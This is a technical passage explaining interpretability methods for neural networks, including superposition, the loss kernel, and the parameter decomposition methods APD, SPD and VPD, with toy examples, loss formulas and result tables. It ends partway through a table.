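Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Many researchers think that language models store more features than this in overlapping directions, which works if few features are active at once. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart, and each is active on a third of the inputs. No pair of axes can separate all three. The average activity is also the same in every direction,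 so PCA cannot single out any axes, and neither can step 3 if the next layer uses the three features equally.

Limited data could be part of the explanation. The gradients for GPT-2 small came from only 500 text sequences, and the results were somewhat better for TinyStories-1M, where the researchers used a larger dataset. However, they did not expect more data to improve the GPT-2 small results enough to matter. The experiments are therefore evidence that removing this kind of degeneracy is not enough to make a language model readable. They do not show that the degeneracy is harmless, since the method may have removed arbitrary features of the weights and still divided the activity into the wrong parts.

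The researchers proposed extending the method to handle more features than dimensions. Several of them later developed the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which splits the weights into parts and allows more parts than dimensions.

### The loss kernel

A whole region of weights can be described without choosing axes for the network's activity. The local learning coefficient is one such description, but it reduces the region to a single number. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) keeps more information by measuring which inputs' losses rise and fall together as the weights vary.

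They draw weights near the trained ones with the same kind of sampler that researchers use to estimate the LLC. For each draw w, they record the loss ℓ(z; w) on every input z. The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses for each pair of inputs,

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

and for most purposes they convert it to a correlation. Suppose the losses on three inputs are u², u² and v², where u and v are weights that vary independently. The first two losses then have a correlation of 1, and neither correlates with the third. Degenerate directions add nothing to the covariance.

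Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between their inputs is zero. They tested this on a two-layer transformer that performs both addition and division modulo 97. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero. Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not establish how the network performs either task. They had also given each task its own set of input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms.

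They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Among 10,000 images, those with strongly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape, colour or subject. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and had distinct areas for dogs, primates and birds. This structure developed during training, beginning with a rough division between animals and objects.

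In another experiment, they mislabelled 1,000 training images and trained the network until it had memorised them. The losses on these images varied about twice as much as those on the others, and the images formed a cluster of their own. A plausible explanation is that fewer settings of the weights can reproduce an arbitrary label than can reproduce a label that follows from features shared with other images.

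The map depends on how tightly the sampler holds the weights near their starting point. Neighbouring images tended to share a colour when the pull toward that point was weak and shared a category when it was stronger, and the results changed little over a range of settings. Neither map is the correct one for the network, since they describe regions of different sizes around the starting point.

Some correlations also have little to do with what the network has learned. Random changes to the final layer's weights raise or lower the loss together on all images with the same label. Because of this, Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network, so they excluded links between images with the same label from their ImageNet maps. They treat the remaining correlations as suggestions for further experiments. The kernel does not identify which parts of the network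 two inputs share, or whether those parts cause the similarity.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related sampling method to group 780,000 token sequences by how Pythia language models respond to them. Such methods rely on the samples staying close to the trained weights, but the samples did not stay close in the LLC tests on Pythia-1B described earlier.

Sampling a region does not remove the dependence on how the weights are scaled either. The pull towards the trained weights is equally strong for a change of 0.1 in any weight. In the original two-neuron network, changing neuron A's outgoing weight by 0.1 changes its slope by 0.2. After we rescale the neuron by 10, the same change alters the slope by 2. Two networks with the same function can therefore have different loss kernels. Adam and colleagues suggest that a version of the kernel defined for unlimited data might not have this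 problem, but they have not constructed one.

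## How do parameter decomposition methods split a network's weights into parts?

The interaction basis divides up a layer's activity. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights θ as a sum of vectors in parameter space,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each vector, or parameter component, has one entry for every weight in the network. Infinitely many lists of vectors have the right sum, so the methods add two more conditions. Any one input should need only a few of the components, and each component should be as simple as possible.

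A single component containing the whole network would explain nothing, because every input would need it. Using one component per neuron would be accurate, but there would be many components, and many neurons take part in several unrelated computations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* derives the conditions from the principle that the best description of the data is the shortest. The description lists the components that the network needs to process each input.

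### Components as directions of freedom

The two-neuron network has the weights (2, 1, 3, 1, −4, −1). They are the sum of a component for neuron A, (2, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0), and a component for neuron B, (0, 0, 0, 1, −4, −1). At x = 2, neuron B is off, and it stays off if we remove any fraction of its component. At x = 5, removing half of B's component changes its contribution from −1 to −0.25 and the output from 32 to 32.75. B's component is therefore a degenerate direction only for inputs up to 4.

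The same should hold for mechanisms in large networks. Suppose, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* does, that a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, which may involve many neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along this component changes the output on inputs where the model uses the fact, but on every other input we can shrink the component to zero without any effect. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, connect this idea to singular learning theory. If a network's weights have many degenerate directions on the full training data, they probably have more on any subset of it.

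On a single input, most directions in weight space have no effect on the output. A layer's weights act on just one activation vector, so any weight change that acts only on directions perpendicular to that vector leaves the layer's output the same. Most such changes have nothing to do with a mechanism. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for one fixed set of components that works for every input in a dataset, with most of the components unused on any given input.

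### Full vectors and gradients: APD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD adjusts the components by gradient descent to reduce three losses.

- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** measures how well a few components reproduce the output. For each input, APD estimates how much every component matters, adds up the k components with the highest estimates, and runs the network with only this sum as its weights. The loss is the difference from the original output.
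- **Simplicity** penalises components that act along many directions or in many layers. For each component in use, it adds up σᵖ over the singular values σ of its matrices, where p is between 0 and 1.

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The penalty's small exponent favours low rank. For example, two matrices with singular values (1, 1) and (√2, 0) have the same sum of squared entries, but with p = ½ the penalty is 2 for the first and about 1.19 for the second.

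The minimality step uses gradients to compute its estimates, called attributions. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each weight, so combining it with a component's entries gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing that component. In practice, APD chooses the top components across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more components than others.

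This design has three weaknesses. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, which rules out large models. Someone has to choose k in advance, although the right number is usually unknown. Gradients can also miss components that matter. In the earlier network that computes a + b − ab, both weights have a gradient of zero at a = b = 1, although removing both would change the output.

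### Rank-one pieces and random removal: SPD

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) was a response to all three problems. It splits each weight matrix W separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ.

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v and outputs u scaled by the result. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent has 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of W, so they can represent features in superposition. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several matrices, it is split into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

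SPD also replaces attributions and the choice of k with a learned value. For every subcomponent, a very small neural network reads the amount of activity along v and predicts the causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1 that says how far the current input needs the subcomponent. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present. The loss is

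L = L_faithfulness + β₁·L_random + β₂·L_layerwise + β₃·Σ|g|ᵖ.

The first term is the same as in APD. L_random is the difference between the outputs of the original and randomly masked networks. L_layerwise is the same difference with only one layer masked at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. Without the last term, a penalty on g, the importance networks could predict g = 1 everywhere, and the masked network would reproduce the original output perfectly. The penalty pushes every g down until the added output error would outweigh the reduction in the penalty.

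As a simple example of this balance, suppose that removing a subcomponent completely would shift the output by c, and removing part of it would shift the output in proportion. With random masks, the average squared error is c²(1 − g)²/3. If the penalty is βg, the sum of the error and the penalty is lowest at g = 1 − 3β/(2c²), or at g = 0 if that is negative. For β = 0.01, a subcomponent with c = 1 gets an importance of 0.985, and one with c = 0.1 gets 0. Like the tolerance ε in the effective parameter count, the penalty weight β therefore sets how small an effect can be before it no longer counts.

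### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Researchers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest network has five inputs, most of which are usually zero. It compresses them into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them, computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b) with a 2 × 5 matrix W. After training, the five columns of W often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When only the third input is nonzero, the product Wx uses only the third column, so the decomposition should have one component per column. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not find these five components, because the number of parts they produce is at most the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

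Both methods found them. The table compares each column of W with the closest matching component, for this network and for a larger one with 40 inputs and ten dimensions. A perfect match would score 1 on both measures.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
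| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components point in the right directions but are about 7 to 11 per cent too short. SPD largely removes this error.

The SPD researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input, between the two steps of each network. The network uses this whole matrix for every input. APD failed on these networks, but SPD found the columns of W as before and split the 2 × 2 identity matrix into two subcomponents, although it could have used up to 20. Many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity, so only the sum of the two subcomponents has a clear meaning.

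A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons that has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input. Because it has fewer neurons than functions, the network spreads each function over several neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check that the components worked separately, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those components. Some components also partly computed the function for a second input.

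Both methods split this network's input matrix into 100 parts, but they split its output matrix differently. APD divided the output matrix into roughly one part per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50 that sends all the neurons' results onward. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k, and SPD's version reproduces the network's calculations more closely. But the researchers did not know in advance which answer to expect, so this part of the test doesn't show that SPD can recover a known mechanism.

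SPD's decomposition also depended on its settings. With a higher penalty on importance, SPD split the output matrix into about one part per function too, and many importances fell well below 1, as they do in the formula above when β is large. The original version of SPD allowed masks to fall below zero, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later found that this splitting largely disappears when they cannot.

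The last toy networks spread the same kind of task over several layers. In a two-layer network, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer network. APD struggled with deeper networks. SPD succeeded on both two-layer and three-layer networks.

### From toy networks to transformers

SPD's importance networks take input from one position at a time, which is a problem for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a network that receives only the activity for the word "bank" may have to give both the same importance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) added a small attention layer so that importances could depend on the rest of the text.

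One test of parameter decomposition used a two-layer transformer that has to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. The decomposition needed one subcomponent in each of the query and key matrices and one in the first value matrix. The second value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

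They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. Suppressing the directions of one or two subcomponents tied to an athlete's name made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence.

### Removal in any combination: VPD

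*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to decompose all the layers of a language model trained on ordinary text. It keeps SPD's subcomponents, masks and importances, but tries to enforce more strictly a requirement that SPD tested only at random.

At each position in a text, a subcomponent with importance g may have any mask from g to 1. The model's output should stay approximately the same for every combination of these masks across all matrices and positions. If all importances are 0 or 1, any set of subcomponents that includes all the important ones must be enough to approximately reproduce the output, even when some of the others are only partly removed.

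Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

In an extreme case, a decomposition could pass the weaker test perfectly and still be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. For every input x in the training data, we could invent a component θ_x that produces the right output by itself, and declare it the only important component on that input. One more component could hold whatever is needed to make the total equal the network's weights. This decomposition fails the stricter test, because adding the components for other inputs to θ_x would generally make the output wrong.

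The strict requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together must be enough for both inputs.

#### Searching for the worst case

Random masks are a poor test of this requirement when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output slightly, half of them by 0.01 and half by −0.01. The total shift is zero when all of them are present or all are removed, and it is typically about 0.09 with random masks. But keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones shifts the output by 5. The researchers found that, without protection against such cases, a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random guessing.

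VPD therefore searches for harmful masks during training. At each step, it adjusts one set of masks by gradient ascent to increase the error, then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce that error. The loss still includes random masks, mainly to stop training from stalling early.

A search that picks new masks for every text would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused circuits always produce some interference, which normally cancels out. If the signs of the 1,000 small shifts vary at random from one text to the next, such a search can always find masks that make the shifts add up, even if the decomposition is good. The researchers want to penalise a single choice of masks that does damage on many texts, so in training they carry the harmful masks over from one batch of text to the next. In their tests, they search afresh but use the same setting for each subcomponent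 throughout a batch.

#### Penalising frequent use

A rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. If both write along the same direction u, their sum is uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank one. The ordinary penalty on importance does not favor separating them. For example, if each mechanism is important at 256 positions, with no overlap, the total is 512 whether they share one subcomponent or have one each.

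VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is used. The penalty is proportional to N·log₂(1 + N), where N is the sum of the subcomponent's importances over a batch, each raised to the power p. In the example, this expression is about 4,609 for the combined subcomponent and 4,099 for the two separate ones together, so splitting the combined subcomponent now lowers the penalty.

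The researchers justify the logarithm by how much the weights can vary. Suppose an error of size δ in a subcomponent raises the loss by aδ² at each of the N positions that need it, and has no effect elsewhere. To keep the total increase below ε, δ must be smaller than √(ε/(aN)). If four times as many positions need the subcomponent, the maximum error is therefore halved, which takes one more bit of precision. A rarely used subcomponent can be less precise because it is a degenerate direction on most of the data.

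The remaining changes are smaller. VPD adds a leftover matrix Δ = W − Σuvᵀ, so the parts always add up exactly to the original weights. The leftover always has an importance of zero, which means that it too must be removable, and a separate penalty keeps its entries small. The full loss is

L = ½·L_worst + ½·L_random + 0.0002·L_importance + 0.0001·L_frequency + 10⁷·L_leftover,

where the first two terms measure the KL divergence from the original predictions. The exponent p in the importance penalties falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty when p = 2 but about 0.16 when p = 0.4, so training becomes gradually less tolerant of small importances.

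### Decomposing a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of texts. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights, but not the embeddings.

A single transformer predicts all the importances from the model's internal activity. Based on its dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. So predicting which parts of a network are needed for an input can take far more computation than running the network.

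The researchers allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each position in a text, or about 2 per cent of those in use. For comparison, the 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432.

The number of subcomponents in use ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. The second layer's query matrix could have a rank of up to 768, but only 15 of its subcomponents were in use. If the decomposition is right, most of that matrix has almost no effect on the model's predictions for this kind of text, so the matrix is highly degenerate.

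#### How well do the parts reproduce the model?

The answer depends on what happens to the unimportant subcomponents. The table gives the model's loss on new text, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss. Only the first row includes the leftover matrices.

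| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each multiplied by a random mask between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

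Using all the subcomponents leaves the loss almost unchanged, but the share of compute still drops to 82 per cent because loss falls very slowly late in training. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. A few hundred subcomponents per position therefore account for much of what the model does, but the missing part took most of the training compute to learn.

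The model does worse when the unimportant subcomponents are removed completely than when random fractions of them remain, because VPD trains on random and harmful masks but never on complete removal. Adding complete removal to the training loss would make those rows of the table look almost perfect. The researchers left it out because a decomposition can pass that test without capturing how the network works, as the lookup table does.

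When the researchers searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and the model's text was still not complete nonsense. They found far more damaging masks with longer searches.

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a feedforward layer with a wider one in which only a few units are active at a time. When each method used its standard training loss, VPD reached a given level of performance with fewer active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, but VPD was less likely to do well only on the objective it was trained on.

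#### What the subcomponents do

Many subcomponents have an easily described role. In the second layer, for example, one subcomponent of the key matrix is important on the word "it", and one of the value matrix is important on "and", "or" and "but". To measure this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the model's success rate was similar to its rate for ordinary transcoders.

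Subcomponents in attention layers also tend to spread across several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer are important at almost every position. Their interaction at a distance of Δ tokens depends on u_QᵀR(Δ)u_K, where R(Δ) is the rotation from the position encoding. Like W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, this quantity stays the same under the head's changes of basis. In several heads, it is large for nearby tokens and small or negative for distant ones, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent text.

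Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect, which supports this reading. Studying one head at a time would have divided this mechanism into several pieces.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman and colleagues developed an alternative to APD that splits up gradients instead of weights. They take an input, choose another at random, and calculate the gradient of the difference between the network's two outputs with respect to its weights, holding the second output fixed as a reference. If the reference were the network's own output on the first input, the difference would be at its minimum of zero, so the gradient would also be zero.

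The method learns a set of directions in parameter space so that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient. It ignores directions that are degenerate on all the data, because moving along them changes no output and they therefore never appear in the gradients. Unlike APD's components, the learned directions don't have to add up to the network's weights, and their length and sign are arbitrary. The method therefore identifies which changes to the weights would affect similar inputs, but not how much of each weight belongs to which mechanism.

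On the network with five inputs and two dimensions, the method found five directions almost parallel to the correct ones. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 per cent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the outputs for the matching input. However, gradients describe only small changes, so the method assumes that the effects of small changes to the trained weights are a good guide to the effects of larger ones.

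### Decomposing only what a task needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and researchers often care about only one ability. Christensen and Smith ran the usual method on a few relevant texts, but Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) explain in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that this leaves the decomposition underdetermined. The activity on a few texts covers only a small part of the space of possible activity, and a subcomponent can read from any direction outside that part without affecting the network's behavior on those texts. A neuron's weights have the same freedom when h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on all the data. Removing the subcomponent can have unpredictable effects on other texts, where the activity is different.

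The method trains on two sets of text at once. On the target texts, the subcomponents have to reproduce the network's output while a search removes amounts of the leftover matrices chosen to disrupt it. On ordinary texts, the leftover matrices are kept in full. The penalty on importance applies to the subcomponents on both sets, so any mechanism used only on ordinary texts moves into the leftover matrices, which are not penalized.

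In the toy network with 100 functions, the researchers targeted three inputs and found exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They then applied the method to the 67-million-weight language model, targeting code in CSS, a language for styling web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7 per cent of the compute needed for the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested.

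The most demanding test used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. The model had learned to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for these Python packages. Vigouroux and Sharkey selected two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed.

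This is stronger evidence than a removal test, because the method does not train subcomponents to work after such a swap. When the researchers decomposed the same two prompts without ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents disrupted unrelated text. But they describe the task as relatively easy, since it involves short, memorised sequences.

### Tying components to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a different way to reach larger models in September 2026. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns a list of numbers for each token, most of them zero. The list has to do two jobs. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the activity in the residual stream from it, and each number acts as a switch for one rank-one component of a weight matrix W. If the incoming activity is x, the switched-on components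 produce

ŷ = Σ g_c·(v_c·x)·u_c,

where g_c is 1 if the c-th number is positive and 0 otherwise. Training reduces the error in the reconstructed activity and the difference between ŷ and the matrix's true output Wx. VPD compares the model's final predictions, so its training signal has to pass through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues compare outputs at the matrix itself, which they believe works better in deep models.

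They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model asked to spot the odd text out succeeded 68, 62 and 57 per cent of the time with their components, and 37, 20 and 22 per cent with VPD's. Guessing would give 20 per cent. In Qwen-3-8B, they also removed the components most closely tied to a chosen feature of the model's activity. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. For VPD, this ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

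VPD did badly in these tests, but they don't measure what it was designed for. It trains on all of a model's matrices together, but here it decomposed them one at a time. The new method also drops two of VPD's main conditions: the components don't have to add up to the weights, and the unused ones don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these conditions, with mixed or negative effects on their scores.

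Dropping the first condition matters because of degeneracy. In the earlier example with h₃ = h₁ + h₂, the weights 5, 1 and −1 produce the same output as 4, 0 and 0, so a loss that compares only outputs is the same for both. VPD has to account for the difference, 1, 1 and −1, by assigning it to the leftover or to a subcomponent that no input in the data needs. The activation-based method can leave it out. Its components may describe very well what the matrix does on typical text, but they do not fully account for its weights.

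## Do parameter decomposition methods find one decomposition or many?

A weight matrix can be split in many ways into parts that add up to it. VPD allowed up to 1,024 rank-one subcomponents for each 768 × 768 value matrix, and 1,024 such subcomponents have about 1.57 million free parameters. Requiring them to sum to the matrix, which has 589,824 entries, still leaves a family of decompositions with roughly 980,000 dimensions. Whether a method has a single answer therefore depends on its other conditions: each input should need few parts, removing the rest should do no harm, and every part should be simple.

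### Splitting a matrix that copies its input

The 2 × 2 identity matrix shows what these conditions can and cannot settle. We can split it along the axes,

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]],

or along the diagonals,

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[½, ½], [½, ½]] + [[½, −½], [−½, ½]].

All four pieces have rank one. The table shows what each piece outputs for three inputs.

| Input | Axis pieces | Axis pieces needed | Diagonal pieces | Diagonal pieces needed |
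|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | (2, 2) and (2, −2) | 2 |
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 2 | (3, 3) and (0, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) and (1, −1) | 2 |

If every input lies on one of the axes, the axis split needs half as many pieces as the diagonal split, and fewer than any other split into two pieces. If every input lies on a diagonal, the diagonal split needs the fewest. But if all the inputs resemble (3, 1), every split into two rank-one pieces needs the same number, including the axis and diagonal splits. These splits form a two-dimensional family.

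Real data would mix these cases. Suppose 1 per cent of the inputs lie on an axis and the rest use both directions. The axis split then needs 1.99 pieces per input on average, and most other splits need 2. The axis split is best, but its advantage is so small that a noisy training process could miss it.

The identity matrix in SPD's five-input toy network, described earlier, receives vectors that point to the corners of a pentagon. If the matrix is split into two pieces, each piece is unnecessary only for inputs along a single line through the centre, and no two corners lie on the same such line. So if only one input is active at a time, the best split uses one piece for each of two corners and both pieces for each of the other three, a total of 8 across the five corners instead of 10. The two corners can be chosen in ten ways, so the best split is not unique.

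Only the sum of the two SPD subcomponents discussed earlier has a clear meaning. The same is true of the 50 subcomponents of the output matrix in the network with 100 functions, which, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, "need not align with any particular basis". If every input makes full use of a matrix of rank r, the ways to split it into r rank-one pieces form a family with r² − r dimensions. For r = 50, this family has 2,450 dimensions, and all the splits in it are equally good and sum to the same component.

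### What removing parts can settle

The lookup table described earlier, with one invented component for each training input, is a more serious kind of non-uniqueness because its components have nothing to do with how the network works. The problem arises even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the network computes 3x and its training inputs are 1 and 2. We can split the weight into a component of 3 for input 1, another component of 3 for input 2, and a third of −3 so that the components sum to the original weight. Using only the component assigned to each input then gives the correct output for both.

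If half of the second component remains when the input is 1, the weight becomes 4.5 and the output is 4.5 instead of 3, so the decomposition fails. If the output must stay the same under every combination of removals, an unneeded component can have no effect on that input, even when only some of it is present. In a layer with no nonlinear function, multiplying the input by that component must give zero.

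*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the same reasoning to argue that VPD should not split one mechanism into ever narrower versions. Suppose a rank-two mechanism were split into many rank-one pieces, each matching one activation vector from the training data, and only the piece that matches the current activation were marked as important. That piece alone would give the right output, but adding random fractions of the others would make the output too large and change its direction.

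Some ties remain even under this test, and better training could not break them. In the earlier network with two redundant parts, A and B, the output is a + b − ab, where a and b are the strengths of the parts and both equal 1 when intact. If we call A important and B unimportant, the output is 1 + b − b = 1 however much of B remains. The same is true with A and B swapped. Either way one part counts as important, so the penalty on importance is the same, and two runs could report different halves of the network as the mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms in this way, because a fraction of them is enough to reproduce the original behaviour. They think the problem may be worse when a method decomposes only the parts relevant to a few texts, since whatever seems inactive ends up in the leftover matrices.

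### What rank leaves open

A rank-one matrix can hold several mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a theoretical example called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with only one active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share exactly the same starting neurons or the same target neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix.

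We can therefore describe the layer with 64 subcomponents or with eight. Both descriptions need exactly one subcomponent on every input, so only VPD's penalty on frequent use favours the 64. If each circuit is active at 128 positions in a batch, N·log₂(1 + N) sums to about 57,400 for the 64 small subcomponents and 81,900 for the eight large ones.

The researchers had seen signs of this problem in subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activity pointed along their read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty discourages such combinations, but the researchers are not confident it is the best choice. They describe rank and frequency as stand-ins for computational simplicity, for which nobody has a general measure. A different stand-in could favour a different decomposition of the same weights.

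### Can the parts add up to the weights?

The condition that the parts sum to the weights is itself an assumption about how networks work. Consider a layer that multiplies a two-dimensional vector by 5, using the matrix 5I, where I is the identity. Suppose the vector stores three features in superposition, in directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next. One might expect three mechanisms, one for each feature: 5v₁v₁ᵀ, 5v₂v₂ᵀ and 5v₃v₃ᵀ. Each multiplies its own feature by 5, as it should. But their sum is

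[[5, 0], [0, 0]] + [[1.25, −2.17], [−2.17, 3.75]] + [[1.25, 2.17], [2.17, 3.75]] = [[7.5, 0], [0, 7.5]],

which is 1.5 times too large. With 100 features spread evenly around the plane, the sum would be 50 times too large.

Replacing the factor 5 with 10/3 makes the sum correct, but the first piece then turns v₁ into only 3.33v₁. The other two have to supply the missing 1.67v₁, so every feature needs all three pieces. Other choices fail too, because a piece that is unnecessary for both v₂ and v₃ must send both of them to zero, and a matrix that sends two independent directions in a plane to zero is the zero matrix.

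Parameter decomposition accordingly treats 5I as a single component of rank two. This is reasonable because the matrix handles all three features with one mechanism, even though the features are distinct. Since v₁ = −v₂ − v₃, its effect on any two of them determines its effect on the third, so no change to the matrix could stop it from acting on v₁ while it still multiplied v₂ and v₃ by 5.

The assumption is harder to defend when several mechanisms share a nonlinear neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and we want to separate what it does with h₁ from what it does with h₂. If h₂ is always 0.5, the neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − 0.5), so a component can remove the weight on h₂ and raise the bias from −1 to −0.5 without changing the output. If h₂ is sometimes 0.2, the bias would have to be −0.8 on those inputs. No fixed component can make both corrections, so a method that requires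 its components to sum to the original parameters has to treat the two uses of the neuron as one mechanism or accept some error.

The simplest toy networks cannot test this assumption, because each of their weights belongs to only one mechanism, so the parts add up automatically. If the assumption fails in a language model, the weights may not split cleanly into small parts, and different runs could divide them differently, each with an imperfect fit.

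Cao and colleagues, whose method drops this condition, argue that the weights alone do not determine which of many possible decompositions corresponds to the mechanisms the model uses. Their results also suggest that a weight-based method can produce components that are active on many of the same tokens, in which case the data give little reason to prefer one split to another, as with the input (3, 1) above. For the matrix they decomposed in Gemma-2-2B, the average overlap between the sets of tokens on which two components were active was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for their own method, where 1 means identical sets. But they applied VPD to one matrix at a time, and the overlap may be smaller when it decomposes a whole model.

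### The effect of settings

The number of parts a method finds can also depend on how researchers weight each term of its loss. In the network with 100 functions described earlier, a strong penalty on importance made SPD split the output matrix too finely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* found that when the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same input.

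In theory, this setting should matter much less. The researchers argue that even a tiny penalty would make the desired decomposition the best one if training were free of noise, arithmetic were exact and unused mechanisms had no influence on the output. In a real network, unused mechanisms have some small influence, and the size of the penalty determines how much influence a mechanism can have and still count as unused.

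The frequency penalty affects a different choice, whether to combine two mechanisms in one subcomponent or separate them. Suppose two mechanisms write along the same direction and each is used at 1,000 positions, with 120 positions using both. A combined subcomponent is important at 1,880 positions, while two separate ones have 2,000 important positions in total. If β is the weight of the frequency penalty relative to the ordinary one, the two penalties sum to N·(1 + β·log₂(1 + N)) for a subcomponent important at N positions.

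| β | One combined subcomponent | Two separate subcomponents | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
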